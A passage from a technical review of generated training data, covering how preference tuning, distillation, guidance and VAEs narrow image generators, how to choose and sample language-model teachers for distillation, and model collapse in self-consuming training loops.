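| Tuned with D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO raised the reward most and lost three quarters of the style coverage. SRPO produced more variety than the original generator on three of the four measures, so tuning does not always reduce variety. But SRPO did not raise the reward, and it ran for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The differences may therefore reflect the amount of tuning as much as the method.

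DivGenBench's prompts specify the variation, such as by naming a particular style of painting. A generator that doesn't follow the prompt therefore counts as less varied, and DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO made FLUX.1-dev worse at following prompts, lowering its GenEval score from 0.663 to about 0.52. An engineer who prompts with only "goldfish" needs images that vary without the prompt specifying how.

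*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) measures how much images for the same prompt vary, using eight images for each of 200 prompts. After training with Flow-GRPO, the average distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of this drop could have been an improvement, since failed images also add variation and the trained model may produce fewer of them. But among correct images alone, the distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24.

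The result most relevant to classifiers is in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which reports measurements of Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training against a reward. Recall, here the share of the original generator's range that the tuned one still reaches, fell from 1 to between 0.22 and 0.29 in two tuned versions. The Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images in a set, fell from 94 to less than 48. In the tests described above, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the best classifiers, and recall predicted classifier accuracy better than any other measure. Those tests measured recall against real photographs, but a generator that loses most of its own range will probably cover less of the range of real photographs too.

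The spread of reward scores is a poor substitute for these measures. In *HPSv3++* (2026), as tuning made images more alike, the spread of one reward model's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while the spread of another's rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

### Correcting the direction of the reward

D²-Align changes what the reward model scores images against. HPS-v2.1 converts the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and its score is the cosine of the angle between them. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt, for scoring only, lowered the score of an overly glossy image. The added word shifts the prompt's embedding. Instead of searching for good words, they learn a shift directly:

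1. Freeze the generator and start with an adjustable vector b.
2. Generate an image for a prompt with embedding e. Compute e₊ from e + b and e₋ from e − b, scaling both to length 1.
3. Form the corrected embedding ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5.
4. Score the image against ẽ instead of e, and adjust b to raise the score. Repeat for 3,000 steps with new prompts.
5. Freeze b and train the generator for 20 steps to raise the corrected score.

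Without the scaling in step 2, ẽ would equal e + (2ω − 1)b, or e + 2b, so every prompt gets roughly the same shift. Chen and colleagues say this shift cancels the reward model's biases. There may be a simpler explanation. Step 4 raises the scores of images from the untuned generator, so b should point towards whatever those images have in common. The generator would then earn part of its reward in step 5 for producing images like those it made before tuning.

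Because D²-Align trains the generator for only 20 steps, its results in the table are not fairly comparable with those of the 300-step methods. Adding the learned vector to DanceGRPO, with the rest of that method unchanged, is a better test. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, tonal variation from 0.259 to 0.437 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. The uncorrected HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, so the correction removed most of the apparent gain in appeal.

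*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to use real images as the preferred examples. Most preference pairs consist of two generated images. The paper reports gains for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. The method's value for producing training data would depend heavily on which real images the developer chose, because a collection of fine photographs is also narrow.

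### What image reward models mark down

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models choose an ugly picture when the prompt asks for one. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs to include flaws such as poor lighting or missing detail. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The reward models then had to pick the image that better matched the rewritten caption.

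HPSv3, a recent reward model, picked correctly 38.1% of the time, compared with 56.5% for HPS-v2.1 and 85.1% for PickScore. CLIP and BLIP, which match images to text and have had no preference training, reached 91.3% and 96.5%. Several of the reward models began as copies of CLIP or BLIP, so the prompts were not too hard for them to understand. Preference training seems to have taught these models to favor an image's appeal over its match to the prompt.

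The same bias affects real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar traits from photography sites. For each, they generated a clean image of the same content and scored both against a caption that specified the flaw. HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of about 0 to 15. The gap was around 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure.

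Generators can pick up such biases from the reward. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO and found that, about 64% of the time, asking for flaws produced an image that matched the request no better than the ordinary image did. The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, because tuning it on PickScore made its images for such prompts more conventionally attractive but did not significantly reduce how often it followed them. Guo and colleagues also warn that FLUX.1-dev has probably had some aesthetic tuning already. If so, Chen and colleagues used an already tuned model as their baseline, and their comparison may understate the total effect.

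Some of the changes are additions that nobody requested. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own reward model. Late in training, around step 780, the generator sometimes added people when the prompt mentioned none, and it drifted towards anime or illustration unless the prompt specified a photograph. A KL penalty delayed these changes. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the faces Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated became more attractive as preference tuning went on.

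### Why a detector needs the rejected pictures

A detector on a roadside camera might have to draw a box around every cyclist. On a wet evening, a cyclist may be a dark smear, half hidden by a parked van. To learn how little evidence is enough, the detector needs training pictures in which the evidence is weak. It also needs pictures of clutter, such as railings and pushchairs, to learn what resembles a bicycle but isn't one. A reward that consistently penalizes blur and bad light makes such pictures rare, especially at a small β.

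An engineer can blur or darken clean pictures with a few lines of code, but adding missing objects afterwards, such as a van or railings, is much harder. Unrequested people cause a different problem if the labels come from the prompt, because they have no label and a person detector trained on the pictures learns to ignore some people.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues' detection results fit this account. The detector trained on Qwen-Image's pictures reached an average precision of 69.5 on new Qwen-Image pictures and 3.1 on real photographs. For the detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, the corresponding figures were 25.5 and 11.9. Objects in Qwen-Image's pictures are evidently easy to find, but preference tuning is only one possible reason.

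### Distillation and compression

The same study includes three distilled generators. They ran for 4 denoising steps instead of 50.

| Generator and distilled version | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL → Turbo | 30.5% → 10.3% | 83.2% → 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large → Turbo | 28.2% → 15.0% | 77.6% → 97.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev → schnell | 19.3% → 16.1% | 95.5% → 94.4% |

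These pairs are closer to a controlled comparison than anything available for preference tuning, and the first two show large losses. The Flux pair shows the smallest loss, perhaps because FLUX.1-dev is already partly distilled, with a network that imitates the effect of guidance. SDXL Turbo, from 2023, did almost as badly as Qwen-Image. But distillation can't explain Qwen-Image's result, because the version tested was an ordinary 50-step generator.

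Another possible cause of narrow images is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Most image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which the VAE expands into pixels at the end. To isolate its effect, Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs with a VAE, trained classifiers on the results and tested the classifiers on untouched photographs.

| What the classifier sees | No VAE | Stable Diffusion 1.5's VAE | SDXL's VAE | Flux's VAE |
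|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

Compression alone lowers the classifier's score by about 14 points when the input is only edges and fine grain, so taste and tuning don't explain all the detail missing in the filter tests. But on full images the drop is only about 3 points, and Flux's VAE does no worse than the one from 2022. The VAE therefore can't explain the decline over time, at least in generators that use one of these three VAEs. It also can't explain repeated poses and plain backgrounds, because the photographs kept their original poses and backgrounds after compression.

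### Guidance does something similar to tuning

Guidance can narrow a generator's output without any change to its weights. Let p(x) be the probability of image x without a prompt and p(x|c) its probability with prompt c. At each denoising step, a guidance scale of w steers towards images in proportion to

p(x|c) · [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w − 1).

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(c|x), the probability that image x belongs to prompt c. Guidance therefore favours images that clearly match the prompt, much as tuning favours images with a high reward. If one picture is a goldfish with probability 0.9 and a less clear one with probability 0.45, a scale of 2 doubles the odds of generating the first rather than the second, and a scale of 7.5 multiplies them by 2^6.5, or about 90. This calculation is exact only for a single noise level, so it is only approximate for finished images.

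Researchers have long used low guidance when generating training data. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) lowered it to vary the poses and viewpoints in a generated copy of ImageNet, and *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* did the same with Imagen. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) compared guidance scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 on a version of ImageNet in which some categories have very few photographs. A scale of 2 was best overall and beat the software's default of 10 by almost 10% on the rarest categories.

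Because guidance and tuning have similar effects, an experimenter could mistake one for the other. Tuning may build in some of the effect of guidance, so that a tuned generator needs a lower guidance scale than its base model. The before-and-after test should therefore compare the tuned and base models at several guidance scales, including the best one for each.

### Selection before any tuning

A developer's taste also affects a generator's images through the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered their web images for resolution, safety and aesthetic quality. According to *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), at most 3% of the test images in ImageNet and five other standard collections would have passed all three filters. The resolution filter may explain much of this, since some of these collections consist of tiny pictures. Still, the generator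 that did best in the classifier tests was trained on a selection that leaves out most ordinary photographs.

Generation then causes a further loss. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared models trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's output with models trained on relevant real images from that generator's training data. The models trained on real images did better. This gap already existed with a generator released in 2022, so undoing a newer generator's preference tuning would not close it.

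Captions also affect how varied the images are. A generator trained on long descriptions may produce a standard picture when given only a category name. That would explain why captions of real photographs helped FLUX.2-klein much more than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Where to look first

An engineer whose generated images train a poor model can check the likely causes in order of cost:

1. Replace a distilled generator with the full version. This takes more computing time but no new training of the generator.
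2. Lower the guidance scale, trying 1 and 2 first.
3. Caption some real photographs and use the captions as prompts. If accuracy jumps, the generator can produce the missing variety but does not do so by default.
4. Pass real photographs through the generator's VAE and train on the results. If accuracy drops sharply, no change of prompt or tuning will help, and the task needs a different VAE.
5. If the developer has released the base model, compare it with the tuned version at the best guidance scale for each, and keep whichever trains the better model. If the two do equally badly, the fault lies in the training data or the design, and the engineer needs another generator or further training on real images.

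## Choosing and sampling a language model that writes training data

Developers also use generators to write training text, such as maths problems with solutions. Researchers call the generator the *teacher* and the downstream model the *student*. An engineer has to decide whether to use a base or a tuned model, which teacher to pick and how to sample from it. Correctness is a bigger concern than with images, because a solution can read well and still be wrong. But developers often release both the base and tuned versions of a language model, which makes it easier to see what tuning changes.

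### Base model or tuned model

A *base model* has not yet been trained on example answers or preferences. Developers usually label its tuned version "Instruct". *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared grade-school maths problems written by the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Each version was given three examples and wrote 1,000 problems. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned one, so the base model's problems were more varied by this measure.

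The tuned model also covered fewer topics. Zhu and colleagues had both versions write 500 messages for a collection of 20 online discussion groups, letting the model choose the group. The base model wrote for 19 of the groups and the tuned model for 14.

But the base model made more mistakes. To measure the quality of individual examples, the researchers mixed one generated problem with three real ones and asked GPT-4o to find the low-quality one. Random guessing would miss it 75% of the time. GPT-4o missed the tuned model's problems 51% of the time and the base model's 44% of the time.

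BARE, short for Base-Refine, uses both models:

1. The base model drafts each example from a prompt with three real examples.
2. The tuned model edits each draft separately. Its instructions are to correct errors, remove ambiguity and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

In one case, the base model wrote an unclear question and answered it wrongly. The tuned model then reworded the question and fixed the reasoning. Editing did not make the problems more alike, as their average similarity afterwards was 0.305.

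Zhu and colleagues then trained small Llama models on 1,000 examples from each source and tested them on real questions. All the drafts in the table come from the 70B models.

| Task | Before training | Base model's data | Tuned model's data | BARE, edited by Llama | BARE, edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 21.8% | 22.4% | 17.8% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| Questions on Wikipedia articles | 33% | 53% | 55% | 54% | 56% |
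| Questions on medical abstracts | 53% | 73% | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| Predicting a program's output | 18.6% | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.4% |

Only the maths results clearly favour BARE. The Wikipedia and medical tests had 100 questions each, so their scores have standard errors of four or five points. The reported 101% gain in maths is doubtful, though. It compares 35.8% for BARE with 17.8% for the tuned model's data, but another table in the paper gives the second figure as 22.4%, which would reduce the gain to 60%.

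The researchers also replaced the base model's drafts with the tuned model's and kept the editing step. Accuracy fell from 29.8% to 25.4% with Llama as editor and from 35.8% to 30.8% with GPT-4o, so the base model's variety added four or five points in maths. Editing the base model's drafts raised accuracy by more, 7 points with Llama and 13 with GPT-4o. Without editing, the base model's problems barely improved the student, presumably because too many were wrong or unclear.

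### When the tuned model writes better data

A base model's output can be less varied than a tuned model's. On the program-output task, Llama's base model copied phrases from the examples in its prompt, and its outputs had an average similarity of 0.468, compared with 0.389 for the tuned model's. The tuned model's data also trained the better student. Tuned data worked best for a spam filter too, which had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed spam and false alarms) of 0.848 when trained on the tuned 70B model's emails, 0.819 with the base model's, and 0.771 with BARE's.

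These comparisons mix the effects of preference tuning with those of training on example answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated the two using Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published copy from each training stage. They had the models continue poems and scored variety as 1 minus the average similarity. Training on example answers lowered the score from 45.4% to 20.8%, and DPO then roughly halved it to 10.8%, so most of the loss came before DPO. Training on examples doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can leave a model either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

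Mistral compared two internal versions of its model Mistral Medium 3 as teachers, one from before preference tuning and one from after. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference-tuned version was "always substantially better", and that its students kept their advantage after their own preference tuning. This is strong evidence that preference tuning does not generally make a model a worse teacher. Image generators still lack a test of this kind.

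This result may not carry over to generated text, however. Mistral's student models learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so they also learned about alternatives that the teacher would rarely write. Narrowing in the teacher's output should therefore do less harm here than it does in a set of sampled answers. The report also gives no figures for this comparison.

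In an earlier phase of training, *Ministral 3* compares the base and tuned versions of a smaller teacher. The tuned teacher's student was clearly better at maths and code, slightly better on tasks with images, and about the same at recalling facts. A tuned teacher may mainly help with tasks where a right answer depends on a chain of correct steps.

### Which teacher

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the teacher that ranks highest on a leaderboard is the best choice, using 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to the same 5,000 maths problems. The researchers trained every student on every teacher's solutions, repeated this with three sets of solutions, and averaged the results over four maths tests. The table shows six of the teachers and three of the students.

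| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B as student | Llama-3.1-8B as student | Qwen-2.5-3B as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 billion | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
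| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |

Qwen-3-4B-Thinking is more than 150 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1 but taught the two weaker students as well or better. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than either of the two smallest teachers, but its students did much worse. Sharing a model family with the teacher may help, since four of the five students were Qwen models, but that doesn't explain why the Llama student also did so well with a Qwen teacher.

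Yang and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict these results from the student's reaction to the text. They compute two numbers for each token of a solution. *Surprisal* is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives the token before training. *Rank* is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 as the most likely. The *rank-surprisal ratio* of a solution is

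sum of min(rank, 100) over its tokens / sum of surprisal over its tokens,

and lower is better. A token with probability 0.8 and rank 1 has a surprisal of 0.22, so its ratio is 4.5. The student already expects this token and learns little from it. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 3 has a ratio of 1.3. At probability 0.0001 and rank 500, the ratio is 100/9.2, or about 11. The measure thus favours text that the student would not have written but would have considered.

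The next table compares several measures' rankings of the teachers with the ranking by student results. As before, 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Measure | Agreement with student results |
|---|---|
| Teacher's size | 0.01 |
| Teacher's own score | 0.23 |
| Share of solutions with the right answer | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Quality according to a language model | 0.52 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |

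The ratio did this well with only 200 solutions per teacher. When Yang and colleagues used it to pick the two best of six teachers for each student, the students averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible picks and 45.7 for the two largest teachers. The agreement of 0.86 is probably optimistic, though, because capping rank at 50 instead of 100 lowers it to 0.70, and the paper reports no test of the cap on fresh data. The training data was also all mathematical.

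Reward scores seem to do better in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The study had 20 teacher models answer the same 100,000 general requests and trained five small student models on the answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Gemma-2-9b beat Gemma-2-27b for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405B version. In a separate comparison with one student, GPT-4 came last of seven teachers, with an average score of 5.7% compared with 16.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

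The researchers scored every teacher's answers with three reward models, and the scores' agreement with student results averaged 0.57, 0.80 and 0.87. Their own measure reached 0.89, hardly better than the best reward model alone. It divides the average reward by 1 + 3L, where L is the average surprisal of the answers under the student model.

Yang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Xu and colleagues had GPT models judge which of two answers was better. A reward model predicts a similar judgement, so it should predict Xu and colleagues' results fairly well. They suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were shorter and the judges preferred long ones. Reward scores can therefore give an engineer some guidance if the student model will chat with people. The evidence for using them is much weaker if the student has to solve problems or produce input for another program.

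*In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes another measure of fit, which combines the variety of a teacher's text with its suitability for the student. Choosing teachers by this measure improved students' results by 7% on one maths test and 2% on another, compared with using the teacher that scored highest itself. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the measure reached an agreement of only 0.59. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) chooses a teacher for each token as the student writes. It warns that a selection rule based on confidence can pick a teacher that is confidently wrong, for example after training on bad data. In some of its experiments, such a rule improved the student's first attempts but made the student less likely to find a solution within several attempts.

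### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Drawing more samples from a teacher model whose outputs vary little mostly produces similar outputs. According to *Training Language Models for Controlled Stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Sampling again with a new random seed doesn't change those odds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this narrowing to *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no more useful. They write the reward as

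r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and the reference model's probability stands in for how typical it is. Putting this into the closed form of preference tuning gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 60% and 40% of the time. Without the bias, tuning would not change these proportions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, tuning changes the odds in favor of the more typical joke from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, so it appears 92% of the time. A perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent this, because the bias is in the raters' choices.

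To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size. They are in units of HelpSteer's rating scale and use probabilities per token, so they cannot be used directly in the formula above. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, which would make it more helpful even when it is no more correct.

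### Temperature, personas and lists

Changing the *temperature* is the simplest way to vary a teacher's output. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. Undoing the sharpening in the joke example would take a temperature of roughly 6, but Zhu and colleagues found that Llama's tuned models stopped writing coherently above 1.0 and GPT-4o above 1.2.

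Within the usable range, temperature had little consistent effect on students. When Zhu and colleagues raised the tuned 8B model's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, the student's accuracy rose from 42% to 49% on Wikipedia questions but fell from 75% to 72% on medical ones. Accuracy on program outputs also fell, from 22.9% to 20.1%, even though the examples became more varied, with average similarity falling from 0.450 to 0.365. Xu and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped with general requests, where there are more good answers to choose from.

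An engineer can also change the prompt from one example to the next. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with GPT-4o. The table shows the average similarity of the resulting examples, where lower means more varied.

| Prompting method | Emails | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| A different persona for each example | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| Different real examples in each prompt | 0.511 | 0.463 |
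| Several examples in one reply | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-70B base model, for comparison | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Personas made the maths problems as varied as the base model's, but mostly by changing the story around the same sums. A student model that needs practice with fractions gains little from a problem that only swaps an astronaut for a baker. It is safer to vary attributes that matter for the task, such as the operation, the number of steps and the kind of mistake a pupil might make. A list of the 20 discussion groups would also have solved the tuned model's problem with missing topics, but a list can only cover the kinds of variation that the engineer has thought of.

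*Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several answers in one reply, each with its probability. A typical prompt asks for five short stories about a bear, drawn at random from all possible stories. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to such a request is itself a varied set, so a model that usually gives similar answers can still produce one. The prompt can also ask for answers with a probability below 0.10 to get more unusual ones.

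Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems at 1.90 with the ordinary prompt, 2.07 with a request for a plain list and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the figures were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

For the downstream test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions per method. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, solved them all, so only the questions differed between methods. The table shows the average accuracy of three small student models on three maths tests.

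| Source of training questions | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.8% |
| One question at a time | 30.6% |
| A plain list of five | 34.3% |
| Five with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time left the students worse off than no training at all. Asking for a list of questions accounted for most of the improvement over that result, and also asking for probabilities added about two points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts doubt on whether the probabilities help at all. It measured what share of the valid answers to a simple question a model could produce. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all answers produced 92.8% of the valid ones, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. Llama 8B improved slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. Asking for lists is therefore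 well supported, but asking for probabilities is an easy addition that an engineer should test.

Some engineers also generate several answers to each request and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. When Xu and colleagues did this with five answers per request, one student model's average score rose from 13.8% to 13.9% and another's from 16.8% to 17.4%. A single round therefore had little effect, though the effect can differ over many rounds of reuse.

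### Solutions that people find clear

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long *trace* of intermediate steps before they answer, and students often train on these traces. If clear explanations taught models best, an engineer could have people choose the training data. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions about overlapping events, such as where someone else worked while employed at a certain university. They prepared four kinds of trace, all leading to the correct answer:

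- DeepSeek-R1's original trace
- a summary of that trace in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer, also by GPT-4o-mini
- a short trace from a program, which names the type of question and the relevant fact.

For each kind, 25 people rated five examples from 1 to 5. When asked if the reasoning helped them understand the answer, they gave the program's traces 4.86, the summaries 4.53, the explanations 4.29 and R1's traces 3.31. They also found R1's traces by far the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31 for the program's traces.

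The students' results were nearly the reverse. R1's traces produced the most accurate student for three of the four models tested (all but Qwen3-8B), and the program's traces produced the least accurate. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, states that good training signals and good explanations are different things.

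The data fit that conclusion, but the difference may come from the length of the traces rather than their clarity. R1's traces are much longer than the others, so they contain more intermediate steps, and a student that imitates them also does more computation before it answers. A fairer test would compare clear and confusing traces of equal length and content. The study also covers only one kind of question. It shows that human ratings of clarity can be a bad guide for choosing training data, but not that clarity itself does harm.

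Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the steps have to be correct. They trained students on the program's traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. On the questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% with wrong traces, 52.9% with correct ones and 60.3% with none. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with wrong traces, 82.0% with correct ones and 82.9% with none. On a set of real search queries, correct traces beat wrong ones by five or six points. Small students can evidently learn to ignore a short trace. Every final answer was correct, so these results do not suggest that an engineer can tolerate wrong answers in the data.

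### A worked comparison of two teachers

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer has $200 to train a 3-billion-parameter student model on word problems, and 400 real problems to test it with. Teacher A ranks first on the leaderboard and costs 4 cents per example. Teacher B is a smaller model from the same model family as the student and costs 1 cent per example.

The engineer writes a list of operations and difficulty levels, asks each teacher model for problems in lists of five, and collects 200 examples from each for $10 in total. A program checks the answers, and an embedding model flags near-copies.

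| Measure | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96% | 84% |
| Correct examples that are not near-copies | 60% | 85% |
| Usable share of all examples | 58% | 71% |
| Usable examples per dollar | 14 | 71 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio for the student | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Teacher B looks better, but the engineer hasn't yet tested a student trained on either teacher's examples. So the engineer spends another $40 on 800 more examples from each teacher, trains one copy of the student on 500 usable examples from A and another on 500 from B, and tests both. The student scores 41% with A's examples and 44% with B's. With 400 test problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the teachers may well be equally good per example.

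The engineer then chooses on price. The remaining $150 would bring the total to about 2,700 usable examples from A or 11,400 from B. The second figure is probably too high, because near-copies become more common as a collection grows, but B would still supply more usable examples even if half of its total were repeats. The engineer buys from B and could later retrain it on the student's results.

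The choice depends on having a program that can check the answers. If the task were writing legal summaries, which no program can check, 16% of B's examples would teach the student something false, compared with 4% of A's. The engineer could then pay for A, or have B write the drafts and A correct them, as in BARE. A second pilot with unchecked examples would show which option trains the better student.

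## Retraining over many rounds on outputs that people chose

In a single round of selection, Xu and colleagues had a reward model keep the best of five answers to each request, and their student models hardly changed. On the web, selection happens repeatedly, because people post the generated pictures and texts they like, developers train the next generator on those posts, and people then choose among its outputs too. Researchers call repeated training on earlier generators' output a *self-consuming loop*. *Curation* means selecting some of the outputs before reusing them. Over many rounds, curation can eliminate nearly everything except the outputs people mildly prefer, but a loop can lose variety even without curation.

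### Loops without selection

Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of picture 0.1% of the time, and the next generator trains on 1,000 of its pictures. The chance that none of them is of this kind is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, if the next generator reproduces its training data exactly, the kind is lost permanently, because no later generator will train on an example of it. The shares of common kinds also rise and fall by chance, and any share that reaches zero stays there. With 1,000 pictures per round, a single kind would need on the order of a thousand rounds to replace all the others, but rare kinds often disappear within a few.

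Besides errors from finite samples, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists errors that arise in real networks when the network cannot represent the true distribution or when training fails to find the best available network. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examine two early studies that made the idea well known. Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained successors on the models' own output. The models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models also wrote things the first model would never have produced. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) retrained a face generator. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when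 generated and real images have similar statistics, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that many of the alarming results came from discarding the old data in every round. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. When the new stories replaced the old data, prediction error kept rising, and by the eighth round the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they were added to it, error stayed level or fell. Models also got worse, though more slowly, when each round replaced the old data with a larger set of purely generated stories, so the size of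 the training set does not explain the difference.

The same comparison gave a similar result for a generator of molecule shapes, but the error of the face generators still rose slowly even with accumulation. Their faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses. A downstream model that has to recognise people with glasses would perform worse as a result, even if the generators' average error looked acceptable.

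A simple case shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each model fits a straight line to noisy points, and the next model's training points come from that line with fresh noise. If new points replace the old ones, each round adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so the error grows without limit. If the points accumulate, only 1/i of the data is new in round i. The fresh noise then moves the line 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total expected error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the error stays bounded in almost every individual run, not just on average over many runs.

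Whether such a bounded loss counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase in error, so they saw collapse in their face generator. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw none in the same graph because they required error to grow without limit. Error can also grow for reasons other than lost variety. If each round fits a bell curve to n samples from the previous round's curve, the expected squared error of its centre grows by σ²/n per round, where σ² is the original variance. That error comes from random shifts in the centre, although the curve also narrows over time.

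*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) probably has the most useful definition of collapse for someone choosing training data. It compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, error that levels off well above its original level is a real loss.

Later papers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that even when a loop receives fresh real data every round, the error from truncating the diffusion process is enough to push the generator progressively away from the real distribution. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) objects that collecting more real data helps only communities that can afford it. Speakers of a language with little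 written text may not have an older collection of real data to keep.

### When people choose what goes back in

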